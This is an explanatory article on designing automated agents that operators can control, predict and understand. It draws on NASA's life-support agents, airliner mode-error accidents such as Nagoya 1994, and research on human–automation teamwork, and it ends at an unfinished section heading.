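# Controllability, predictability and communicativeness as design goals for agents that manage systems

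## Agents that manage systems, and three things asked of them

A system management agent is a computer program that monitors, configures, repairs or controls another system on its own for long periods. The managed system may be a spacecraft, a life-support plant or a fleet of servers. People remain responsible for the system, and those who may intervene in the agent's work are called its operators. Operators do other work most of the time, so they need to be able to redirect the agent, foresee what it will do and learn what it is doing.

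An agent might manage the air in a sealed habitat so that six people can breathe. It reads the oxygen and carbon dioxide sensors, opens and closes valves between the crew's quarters, a greenhouse and the storage tanks, and runs a scrubber to remove carbon dioxide from the air. If a valve sticks, the agent looks for another route for the gas. NASA ran roughly this kind of agent in ground tests in the 1990s, with crewed missions to Mars in mind.

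The main reason to use such an agent is that people have too little time to manage the systems themselves. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) cites a possible timetable for 600 days on the planet's surface that leaves each crew member about one hour a day to monitor, inspect, calibrate, maintain and repair everything on the base. During space shuttle missions of the same period, dozens of people monitored systems around the clock.

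Operators with one hour a day have to rely on supervisory monitoring, which means checking on the automation from time to time and stepping in only when needed. Dorais and colleagues wanted this to take little effort, so they asked for a status display that is quick to scan, notices of important events that stand out enough that nobody has to watch for them, and easy access to recent activity and configuration changes for someone who arrives in the middle of a problem.

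### Controllability, predictability and communicativeness

Controllability is how far operators can redirect, limit, suspend, override or reconfigure the agent while it runs. In the habitat, this includes whether the engineer on duty can halt the oxygen transfer for an hour, or lower the carbon dioxide limit, without shutting down the whole program. Predictability is how well operators can foresee what the agent will do, including in unusual conditions such as a sensor failure during a wheat harvest. Communicativeness is how well the agent tells the right people at the right time what it is doing, why, and what it cannot handle.

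Engineers call part of that last requirement "cognizant failure", a term that Dorais and colleagues take from the roboticist Erann Gat. Most automatic control rules work only within a certain range of conditions, and near the edge of that range the system can become unstable. A rule with cognizant failure checks whether it has left its range and alerts a higher-level module if it has. Without this check, the air agent would keep applying a rule that no longer fits and could not report the problem.

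An agent can have one of these properties and lack the others. Suppose the air agent logs every valve movement with a reason and sends the log to the engineer, but accepts no new command until its current plan is finished. It is communicative, but nobody can redirect it for several hours. If it instead had a hand switch that always worked and no display, the engineer could stop it at any time but would not know when to. A simple box that opens the oxygen valve whenever the reading drops below a fixed value, with neither switch nor display, is only predictable. An agent that draws up a new plan every few minutes may explain each plan accurately and still be unpredictable, because nobody could have guessed the plan beforehand.

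### Modes, roles and control authority

A mode is a configuration of the agent or the managed system that determines what effect an input or event has. For example, when a technician unplugs an oxygen sensor, its reading falls to zero. In its normal mode, the air agent responds to a zero reading by opening the oxygen valve and sounding an alarm. In its maintenance mode, it ignores the reading. A technician who is wrong about the mode will fail to predict what the agent does, however simple its rules, and may cause it to release a lot of oxygen into the cabin. Predictability can therefore depend on communicativeness, and the more modes an agent has, the more important it is to show the current one clearly.

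A role is the set of tasks and responsibilities that a person or an agent has at a given time. For example, a crew member may be the engineer on duty until noon and then tend the greenhouse. Roles determine who should be told about a failing scrubber and who may order the agent to work around it, so an agent with an out-of-date list of roles will send an accurate warning to the wrong person.

Control authority is the right to issue commands to a given part of the system at a given time. People and agents can divide it. For example, an engineer may work the oxygen valves by hand while the agent continues to remove carbon dioxide. Dorais and colleagues imagined a similar division, in which a crew member borrows a rover's camera while the rover continues its mission. The division has to be explicit. Otherwise, when the engineer closes a valve, the agent detects falling oxygen and reopens the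 valve, undoing a command it had accepted.

### What "more autonomous" can mean

Autonomy is how much the agent decides and does without a person's involvement. Designers usually fix it in advance or let the user choose only between automatic and manual. Dorais and colleagues define adjustable autonomy as a system's ability to change its level of autonomy to one of many levels while it operates. A person, another system or the agent itself may make the change. Dorais and colleagues list four things that "level of autonomy" can refer to and illustrate each with a rover; the right-hand column below applies them to the habitat.

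| What the level refers to | The rover of Dorais and colleagues | The air agent |
|---|---|---|
| How complex its commands are | Looking for layers in a rock, compared with driving straight for 10 metres | Keeping the cabin breathable through the harvest, compared with opening one valve |
| How many subsystems it controls | Motion and science equipment, compared with only one of them | Oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity, compared with oxygen alone |
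| When it overrides manual control | Overriding a user's command that would cause harm | Refusing an order to vent the cabin |
| How long it runs unattended | A year, compared with a day | The whole mission, compared with one night |

These can vary separately. A household thermostat, Dorais and colleagues' simplest example of autonomy, runs unattended for years but executes only the most elementary commands. They also affect controllability differently. An agent that accepts more complex commands or runs for longer can remain as easy to redirect as before, but one with more power to override manual control is less controllable by definition. Dorais and colleagues still wanted some of that power, so that a person driving the rover by hand could not accidentally drain its batteries or overturn it. The same protection in the habitat would stop a crew member from venting the cabin by mistake,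 but it would also get in the way if venting were the quickest way to put out a fire.

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described the options open to designers as a single scale of ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a machine performing the entire task without assistance or direction. The scale is a convenient measure of how a person and a machine share one task, but no single level describes an agent that runs the oxygen alone, shares control of the carbon dioxide with an engineer, and can safely go unattended for a night but not for a week.

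Dorais and colleagues expected that crews with completely autonomous systems would still struggle to repair them, to get them to do exactly what was wanted, and to understand and predict their behaviour. They proposed adjustable autonomy as a remedy. It plainly helps operators get a system to do what they want, but it is less clear whether it helps them predict what the system will do, because each additional level of autonomy is one more configuration to keep track of.

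### Software as a team player

Researchers at NASA's Johnson Space Center had been working on these complaints for some years. In *Making intelligent systems team players*, Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues (1991) evaluated NASA's intelligent fault management systems, which help people deal with equipment failures as they happen, and recommended improvements to the systems and their user interfaces. A companion overview for designers explained what it means for an intelligent system to be a team player and described how common design problems affect reliability and usability.

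The change of outlook is clearest in a conference paper by some of the same people, *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management* (Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery, 1992), which treated the user as one of the subsystems in a larger distributed system. It separated the design of displays and controls from the design of the interaction, for which designers must identify the activities and information that let people and programs coordinate. On this view, a habitat could have a well-designed air-quality screen but a poor air agent, if nobody had worked out what the engineer needs to know before taking over a valve.

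By 2003 the Johnson group was calling its own software "system management agents". *Agent-Supported Mission Operations Teamwork* (Malin, 2003) lists among its goals that agents be easy to supervise and direct, with smooth transitions into close supervision. In a simulated demonstration, the user asks an agent in charge of air processing to run a leak test on a nitrogen tank. The agent asks whether to run it now or plan it for later, reports that the oxygen generation system is shut down and the test can go ahead, and waits for approval. The user can refuse or abort the test, and the agent can abort it if test conditions change or a higher-priority action becomes necessary. The user has a good deal of control and information in this exchange, but would have to know the agent's priorities to foresee an abort for a higher-priority action.

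David Woods of Ohio State University, a co-author of the 1991 report, developed the theme further in *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002). He and Christoffersen objected to the habit of blaming "human error" when people and machines working together fail. They argued that many such combinations perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to make up for uncommunicative machines.

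Two years later, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) turned the idea into a list in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They began with what people need to work together: an often tacit agreement to cooperate (the "Basic Compact"), the ability to predict and direct one another, and common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. To meet the ten challenges, an agent must honour the compact, model the intentions of others, be predictable, be directable, reveal its status and intentions, interpret other people's signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help manage attention, and limit the effort coordination takes.

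Controllability corresponds to what Klein and colleagues call directability. They favoured achieving it through policies, which are explicit limits on behaviour that people can change while the agent runs, without rewriting its code or needing the cooperation of the component they govern. For example, a policy might forbid the air agent to draw on the reserve oxygen tank at night. Policies also make the agent more predictable, at least in the actions they cover.

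Their list includes mutual predictability, which is a stronger demand than predictability because the agent must also be able to predict people. They found it ironic that making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable, and that operators may hesitate to adjust their own habits to a system that keeps adjusting to them.

Communicativeness is spread over several of the challenges. The closest equivalent is revealing status and intentions, which includes upcoming actions as well as current ones. The compact also obliges an agent to signal when it can no longer do its part, and attention management requires it not to overload people with trivial messages. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that this is hard. Automation often compensates for a developing fault without any outward sign until it nears its limit, and a person then has to take over late and unprepared. Their example came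 from aviation, but the air agent could do the same by running its fans faster and faster as a filter clogs, while the air readings stay normal. The usual solution is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but in their experience such alarms typically go off too early or too late.

### Control or delegation

All of this work assumed that people would want agents. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, was not convinced that they should. He debated the question at two conferences with Pattie Maes, who led research on software agents at the MIT Media Laboratory. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) reproduces parts of their debate.

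Shneiderman's alternative was direct manipulation, his term for interfaces that keep the objects of interest in view and let people act on them by pointing, in small, reversible steps with immediate results. He argued that people feel in control when they can foresee the effect of an action, and that people who feel in control will take responsibility for what they do. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, Shneiderman (1997) describes how adaptive systems can undermine this sense of control. After a surprising change, users have to stop and work out what happened, and they may be unable to predict the next change or undo the last one. Asking them beforehand helps but interrupts their work. He also complained that agent designs rarely let anyone monitor the agent's performance, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for a failure. As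 evidence, he mentioned pilots who switch off automatic devices and owners of video recorders who do not trust themselves to program them, but he gave no figures for either.

During one of the debates, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was taking pictures with it at the time, and most came out blurred because the camera focuses on whatever is at the centre of the frame and he had pointed it at the stage in general. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for giving no instructions, and allowed that the photographer and the manufacturer might also be partly to blame.

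Twenty years earlier, Maes said, nothing on a computer changed unless its user changed it. Now computers gave access to a vast network that changed constantly, the typical user had no training, and the number of tasks kept growing. She argued that people in that position delegate, as they do with a car mechanic, and do not mind losing control over the details if the job is done well enough. Users could also limit what an agent did. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods for its owner, who might tell it to ask $12 for a music CD, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months. She agreed that users must understand what an agent does and be able to bypass it, and considered both design problems.

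Maes and Shneiderman ended closer together than they began. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptation beneath the surface as long as what the user sees stays predictable. For example, a car engine can adjust to temperature while the driver only turns the key. Eric Horvitz later took up the debate and proposed principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation, which he illustrated with a program for scheduling meetings.

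That settlement suits a driver better than it suits the operator of a life-support plant. The driver can ignore the engine's adjustments on almost every journey, but the habitat's engineer is responsible for the machinery beneath the surface and needs to know when a fan speeds up to compensate for a clogged filter. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she had concentrated on applications where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page. Shneiderman answered that operators who are unsure how an automatic system will behave are likely to disengage it in an emergency, even when it could have helped. Maes's argument from workload still applies to the habitat, though, since a crew with an hour a day for all its equipment cannot run the air system by hand.

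## Airliner flight automation: modes that pilots lost track of

Airline pilots supervised complex automation daily before NASA tested its life-support agents, and investigators have recorded the difficulties pilots had with it in unusual detail. An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to reach or hold a target, such as an altitude, a heading or a rate of descent. An autothrottle adjusts the engines. Pilots type a route with its altitudes and speeds into a flight management system, which calculates a path and supplies the targets to follow it, in principle from shortly after takeoff to the landing.

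Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, described the flight automation on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots enter the full flight plan on a keyboard, but they can also dial single targets into a separate panel, which is quicker when an air traffic controller suddenly asks for a turn. Either way, they must also engage a mode that acts on the new target. Abbreviations on each pilot's main display show which modes are active.

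Pilots can change the mode themselves, but the system also changes it when the aircraft reaches a target, such as switching from climbing to holding an altitude. It may also change mode to protect the aircraft. For example, if a pilot requests a climb so steep that the speed falls too far, the system abandons the requested rate and switches to a mode that keeps the speed safe. These automatic changes can happen while both pilots are busy with something else.

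On one airliner that Sarter and Woods described, pilots set both the rate and the angle of descent in the same window, so similar entries can have very different effects depending on the mode. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same there as an angle of 2.5 degrees. At a typical approach speed, a 2.5-degree path loses between 600 and 700 feet per minute, so a pilot who mistakes the mode may descend about four times too steeply. Investigators thought this kind of confusion was a likely explanation for the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg.

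An A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after its automation changed mode. Selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude engaged a mode called "open descent", which idled the engines and ignored any altitude limits in the flight plan. Sarter and Woods inferred that the pilot did not know he was within the 200 feet, and so had no reason to check the mode display. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to speed up from idle and prevent the crash.

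Psychologists call an action a "mode error" when it would be right in one mode but the device is in another. They developed the idea for simple devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user acts. Sarter and Woods argued that the idea needed to be extended to automation that changes mode by itself, because a pilot can then err by failing to intervene. They called the ability to track and anticipate what such a system does "mode awareness".

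### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300 from Taipei, was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand. According to the official Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), he accidentally triggered the "go lever", a control on the thrust levers that makes the automation abandon the landing and climb. The aircraft was at about 1,000 feet, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary, *Airbus 300B4-622R*. The engines sped up and the aircraft rose above its approach path.

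The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to get back down. The captain warned him repeatedly about the go-around mode, but the first officer did not disengage it. The crew then engaged the autopilots with the mode still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb while the first officer, on the captain's instructions, kept pushing to descend.

Two parts of the A300's tail control its pitch. The control wheel moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot can also tilt the whole tailplane, or horizontal stabiliser, to relieve a lasting load on the elevators. As the first officer held the elevators nose-down, the autopilot compensated by driving the stabiliser towards its nose-up limit. When the aircraft slowed, automatic stall protection added full thrust, which raised the nose further. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and fell. Seven of the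 271 people on board survived, according to the NTSB (1994), the American accident investigation board.

The captain had named the mode aloud, but the pilots did not understand how it would respond to a push on the wheel. They apparently expected the first officer's push to overpower it. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper on such accidents, distinguishes misidentifying the current mode from misunderstanding how that mode behaves. The crew at Nagoya made the second mistake, which a clearer mode label would not have prevented.

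The automation fell short of all three design goals to some degree, but most directly of controllability. The pilots could have disconnected the autopilot with a switch, but pushing on the wheel, the instinctive way to overrule it, left it engaged and working against them, with the pilot controlling the elevators and the autopilot controlling the stabiliser. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that made the autopilot disconnect under a hard push in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. The automation also communicated poorly, because no warning directly indicated that the two surfaces were opposed. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport* reported that the commission faulted the design of the flight-control computers, the pilots' actions and their training.

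### What pilots could predict

Pilots who land safely can also misunderstand the automation, but accident records do not measure how common this is. In the late 1980s Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation, surveyed Boeing 757 pilots. Of those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% that there were modes and features they did not understand.

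Sarter and Woods put the same statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline and got similar results. They also asked the pilots to describe actual surprises. They sent 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies. The pilots gave 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded and 38 of confusion over how the system calculated and flew a descent. These counts show what kinds of surprise occurred but not how often, because the survey asked for surprises and most pilots did not reply.

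In one report, controllers told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the pilots did not update the cruising altitude in the flight management system. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots worked out why and started the descent, the system took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path.

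Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews training for the 737-300. The pilots soon learned the standard procedures, but even in the last sessions many struggled to apply what they knew to unfamiliar situations. For example, a pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff but be unable to say what it would do during an abandoned one.

In Sarter and Woods's main experiment, 20 pilots each flew a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and six were finishing their training. The researchers designed the flight around problems they had already collected, and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse on tasks that required understanding or anticipating the modes.

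| Task or question | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle when abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Expect both of the main autothrottle indications during the takeoff run | 5 |
| Recall the height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave approach mode late in an approach | 3 |
| Foresee the protective mode change after too steep a climb | 9 |

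If a pilot abandons a takeoff below 64 knots by pulling back the thrust levers, the autothrottle pushes them forward again. Sixteen pilots described pulling the levers back and braking without mentioning the autothrottle, and only three of them realised the omission when asked about it. When asked how they would leave approach mode if a controller ordered a sudden turn, which might be needed to avoid a collision, 14 pilots suggested at least one method that would not have worked.

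Nine of the 14 experienced pilots foresaw the protective mode change, but none of the six trainees did. Even so, some of the experienced pilots were surprised by gaps in their own knowledge, and one said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The study was small, and its participants were volunteers. Several results measure what pilots could recall when questioned, which may differ from what they would do in an emergency. Two pilots, for instance, said they would hold the thrust levers back by hand "just in case", which might have worked even though they did not understand the mode. Reliance on recall is less of a concern for one result, the delay in noticing a failure. Late in the approach, the experimenters removed the radio signal that guides the descent, and its indicator disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight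 at the display.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, described an "automation surprise" as a case where the automation does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they did. The pilots' expectations may differ from what the system is set up to do for some time before anyone notices. They found that such surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an instruction just beforehand, its users didn't fully understand how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. Crews usually discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, which could leave them little time to recover.

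*Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) studied pilots flying full simulated missions on the newer, more heavily automated A320. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and there seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene late or not at all. Sarter and Woods thought the system's greater autonomy and the tighter links between its parts might be responsible.

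### Feedback and redirection

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that the trouble lay in poor feedback, not in the amount of automation. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine, and the autopilot corrected for the resulting turn until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. On another aircraft, the autopilot kept the wings level as fuel leaked from one side, and the crew found out only because the second officer noticed an odd fuel reading.

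Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to a first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would not have been flying in either case, but the first officer would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." The captain would then have looked for the cause much sooner.

Norman supported the argument with an accident that involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer did not notice because the captain rarely answered him even when well. Norman concluded that silence causes the trouble, whether it comes from a machine or a person. But the case weakens his comparison, because it shows that human crews do not always talk. When captains in a United Airlines simulator study pretended to be subtly incapacitated, a quarter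 of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman planned to test his thought experiment in a simulator but had no results yet.

An autopilot of that period turned the same control wheel the pilots used, so an attentive crew could have seen the wheel slowly rotate, and Norman did not claim that the autopilots had hidden anything. In an informal NASA simulation of the fuel leak, a second officer who had read the original incident report still missed it. Norman wanted automation that would comment on such trends as a colleague might. He wrote that programming it to report one known symptom would be easy, but that nobody yet knew how to make it recognise unfamiliar ones and mention them without becoming a nuisance. He thought existing automation was intelligent enough to take over from people but not to keep them informed, and that it should become either less intelligent or more intelligent.

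Woods and Sarter developed the point about feedback by distinguishing a system's observability from the availability of data. Observability depends on how much work a person must do to extract meaning from a display. A pilot must read each mode abbreviation in the cockpit and work out what it implies, whereas the moving map of the route shows at a glance where the aircraft is going. They wanted displays that draw attention to mode changes and indicate what should happen next.

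The first officer at Nagoya kept pushing on the wheel even though he could feel it resisting strongly. Better feedback would probably have helped, but he also needed an effective way to change what the autopilot was doing. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods asked for automation to be designed with two properties from the start. Observability lets people see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, which covers communicativeness and part of predictability. Directability lets them redirect it smoothly when they see a need, which is close to controllability.

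An off switch provides little directability. Woods and Sarter criticised designs in which the person's only remedy is to take over completely. With such designs, either the machine does the whole job without using what the person knows, or the person takes over a deteriorating situation without the machine's help. They wanted people to be able to correct part of a solution, or its general direction, and leave the rest to the automation.

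In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center set out a fuller list of requirements. He argued that because pilots are responsible for the safety of a flight, they must be in command of it. To command effectively, they must be involved, and to be involved, they must be informed. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it must behave predictably. The automation should also monitor the pilots, and each should have information about the other's intent.

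Pilots also need to stay involved, which goes beyond controllability, predictability and communicativeness. An informed pilot who has nothing to do may still lose track of what the aircraft is doing, so the designer has to leave the crew some of the work. This is practical on a flight of a few hours with two pilots at the controls, but much less so for a crew on Mars.

### The case for automation that limits pilots

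Critics of cockpit automation agreed that flying had become safer. Norman noted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread and that most people credited the automation. Airbus's accident statistics show lower fatal accident rates for each successive generation of airliner, and the lowest rates for airliners that limit what pilots can do. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of automation, because engines, collision warnings and training improved over the same decades. Woods and Sarter thought that few surprises ended in accidents partly because pilots were skilled at working around awkward designs. Still, anyone proposing to remove automation has to account for the accidents that automation prevents.

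Some manufacturers blamed the users. Woods and Sarter quoted a 1997 Airbus presentation that attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" to "clear misuse of automation". They objected that a design that reliably leads competent people into the same mistake is part of the cause.

Airbus also argued for restricting pilots. In normal operation, the A320's flight-control computers prevent a pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling the aircraft into a stall. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can therefore pull the stick fully back at once, without judging how much the aircraft can take. Boeing lets 777 pilots exceed similar limits by pushing or pulling harder. The A320's limits reduce controllability at the extremes, but they are fairly easy to predict because they stay the same across flight phases.

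That argument depends on the computers having correct information. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft responded to faulty readings from a single sensor on each by repeatedly moving the stabiliser to push the nose down. The pilots tried to counter it but could not regain control, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had designed the software to make the aircraft handle more predictably near a stall and had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

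### Certification

For years, airlines and crews bore much of the burden of avoiding mode errors. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) noted that the American airlines' trade association had called for near-term action by "carriers or their pilots" to prevent common mode errors. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still described automation surprises as a significant safety concern and reported that researchers disagreed fundamentally about how to reduce them.

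Since 2006, US certification standards for large airliners have required designers to minimise crew confusion about the behaviour of autopilot and autothrottle systems. The displays must show the current mode, any mode armed to take over, and mode changes, including those the system makes by itself. The position of a switch does not count as an indication. Under the same rule, an autopilot must not create a hazard when a pilot applies force against it, as happened at Nagoya.

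A broader rule followed in 2013, after a similar one in Europe. It covers all the equipment a crew uses in flight. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The crew must also be able to tell what effect their actions have had, where safety depends on it. But regulators apply these standards mainly to new designs, and manufacturers can keep building an older type for decades with many of its original systems approved under earlier rules.

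## NASA's life-support agents: suspending, overriding and reconfiguring automatic control

Unlike a pilot using an autopilot, the engineers who supervised NASA's life-support agents were not usually at the controls. The agents ran for months at a time while the engineers worked on other things in their offices. The team at the Johnson Space Center in Houston therefore needed ways for a person to take over one valve or subsystem, do a job manually and return control to the agent, which kept running everything else in the meantime. They built two agents and tested both on real equipment. One managed air for a sealed-in crew in 1997, and the other managed waste water recycling in 2001 and 2002.

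### The air and water tests

In the air test, two men and two women lived in a closed chamber for 91 days. Wheat in a separate chamber produced enough oxygen for one of them, and physical and chemical equipment recycled the air for the other three. The agent moved oxygen from the wheat to the crew and carbon dioxide from the crew to the wheat. For part of the test it also stored oxygen for an incinerator that burned the crew's solid waste every four days, and the wheat absorbed the carbon dioxide from the burn. The agent ran day and night from 6 October to 19 December.

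*Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) reports that in earlier tests, engineers watched the data and adjusted the controls from a console for two eight-hour shifts a day. With the agent, routine console work took six to eight hours a week. Each incineration required another six hours, and each planting and harvest another three. The table converts these figures to weekly totals, assuming one person per shift, an incineration every four days and a harvest about every 20 days.

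| Work at the console | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Before: two eight-hour shifts a day | 112 |
| With the agent: routine work | 6 to 8 |
| With the agent: incineration | 10.5 |
| With the agent: planting and harvest | about 1 |
| With the agent: total | about 18 to 20 |

Weekly staffing hours fell to roughly a sixth of their earlier level, or to seven to nine hours in weeks without a burn. The comparison is rough. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery (2003), in *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System*, put the earlier staffing at three shifts a day, which would be 168 hours a week. They also pointed out that people still had to be present to run the equipment that the agent did not control, so the software had not yet been left unattended.

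More than half of the remaining work was for incineration. The incinerator had its own control software, which ran only during burns, and someone had to start it and reconnect its data by hand each time. Engineers also had to calibrate sensors, copy data logs to a central computer three times a week, and adjust the control strategy as they learned how the wheat behaved.

The water agent did run on its own, controlling more than 200 sensors and actuators in four linked subsystems. In the first, microbes consumed organic matter and ammonia. A reverse-osmosis unit then forced the water through membranes at high pressure to remove inorganic compounds. An evaporator recovered more water from the leftover brine, and a final stage brought the water to drinking quality. Volunteers donated the waste water, and no crew depended on the output.

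At first the manager of the water team wanted someone in the laboratory overnight and at weekends. From February 2001 until the test ended in April 2002, she let the agent run unattended. Control engineers took turns being on call and checked on it about every six hours, often from an office or from home. Bonasso and colleagues reported that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of the test period's 6,768 hours (98.75%) and was down for the other 84. The percentage does not measure the quality of the agent's decisions or the uptime of the water equipment, which had to stop about 25 times because of hardware failures.

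### One task through three tiers

Both agents used an architecture called 3T, which researchers first developed for robots. The top tier is a planner, which schedules tasks such as burns and harvests. The middle tier, the sequencer, chooses a procedure for each task to suit current conditions. The bottom tier, the skill manager, operates the pumps and valves and reads the sensors. All three run at once, but the planner works on a time scale of a few minutes, the sequencer half a minute and the skill manager one second (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson, *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy*, 2005).

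Malin and Schreckenghost (2001), in *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed*, traced one task, preparing for an incineration, down through the tiers and back up:

1. The planner passes the sequencer a task: accumulate oxygen for the burn.
2. The sequencer checks the current conditions and finds that preparation has not started. It selects the opening steps, which are to empty a buffer tank, stop the normal oxygen transfer and issue a message.
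3. The skill manager carries out these steps by switching a pump on, closing an isolation valve and switching the pump off.
4. As oxygen accumulates, the skill manager measures the pressure in the reservoir and passes the readings up. The sequencer keeps checking them until the reservoir is full.
5. The sequencer then marks the reservoir as full, issues another message and reports to the planner that the task is complete.

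In the 1997 test, saving the oxygen took about a day. During that time, an engineer could intervene at any of the three levels by changing the plan, running a different procedure or operating a valve.

Each tier also had to detect its own failures, a property Gat called cognizant failure. When the water agent turned a valve, for example, the procedure waited, up to a time limit, for a sensor to confirm the valve's new position. If a procedure failed, the sequencer tried another method for the same task. If no method worked, it put the equipment into a safe state, and the planner could draw up a new plan that took the failure into account.

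This works for failures that someone has anticipated and that a sensor can detect. To save money, the water team chose pumps that did not report their speed, so the agent had to infer from the pressure in the tubes whether a pump had obeyed a command, which took three to five minutes. Unanticipated failures are harder to handle. In 2002, Schreckenghost and colleagues still listed as an open problem building software that can tell an expected situation that needs no action from an unexpected one for which nobody has planned a response.

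The sequencer's behaviour was predictable in principle, because it chose from procedures that people had written and each procedure stated the conditions for its use, but in practice the number of conditions grew. The procedure for emptying the evaporator's tank of condensed water originally had two methods. When the engineers connected the evaporator to the other subsystems, they had to rewrite both and add five more. *Interactive Simulation-Based Testing of Product Gas Transfer Integrated Monitoring and Control Software* (1998) describes how engineers tested the sequencer for the air agent against a simulation of the chambers, tanks and incinerator.

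The planner could have made the agents harder to predict, but the water test provides little evidence of whether it did. The four subsystems mostly reacted to whatever water reached them, so they did not need a central plan, and the engineers did most of the planning themselves.

### Taking over part of the work

Schreckenghost (1999), in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, listed the situations in the air test that had called for manual intervention. People intervened when events were new or beyond the agent's control, and when instruments were unavailable. They also did so for safety, or because they preferred a different tactic. In *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues (2004) advised against switching the agent off, although this would have been the simplest response, because it complicates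 the return to full autonomy.

Engineers could block a single procedure or suspend the agent's control of an entire subsystem, depending on the job. For example, the agent was not allowed to inject carbon dioxide into the plant chamber while people were inside. Engineers also suspended the automatic strategy to try a revised one by hand.

The agent kept monitoring the equipment while its control was suspended, because the monitoring software ran separately from the control software. It continued to issue warnings while a person was in charge, and it tracked the person's changes so that its information was up to date when it took over again. By contrast, the autopilot at Nagoya continued to act on the aircraft while the first officer was flying it.

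Either a person or the agent could take a sensor offline for repair or calibration while automatic control continued. Engineers had to take an oxygen analyser offline before calibrating it, because calibration produces high readings. If the agent acted on those readings, it would start removing oxygen from the chamber and could lower the level too far.

Engineers could also change targets and warning thresholds while the agent ran, which made it easy to correct the agent's behaviour without stopping it. But the planner could change these settings too. For example, it altered the gas targets in the airlock for each incineration. An engineer who relied on a remembered setting could therefore be wrong about what the agent would do next.

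Some jobs needed a narrower override than suspending automatic control. Midway through the water test, engineers had to start purging the biological processor's tubes by hand, which often lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. The control team added a "Purge By Staff" item to the display. For 20 minutes after someone selected it, the agent still issued the low-pressure warning but did not shut anything down. The time limit protected against someone forgetting to restore the shutdown. But it also meant that the mode ended by itself, much like the modes that surprised airline pilots, so an engineer who needed 25 minutes could still trigger the shutdown.

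Engineers could rewrite a procedure while the agent was running. The sequencer fetched procedures from a library as it needed them, so a new version took effect the next time the task came up. The engineers made many such changes in the early months. After the first month, the control team had to discuss each change with the water team at a weekly meeting before installing it, so the people responsible for the equipment at least knew in advance that the agent's behaviour would change.

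The water subsystems were loosely connected, which also made it safer to stop one. If the reverse-osmosis unit shut down, the final stage ran out of water, the evaporator ran out of brine, and both went into standby. The water level in the biological processor rose, and its feed pump slowed to a stop. An engineer who wanted to work on one unit could mark it as unavailable, and the others would redirect their water to a tank or a drain.

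### The blower and the heat exchanger

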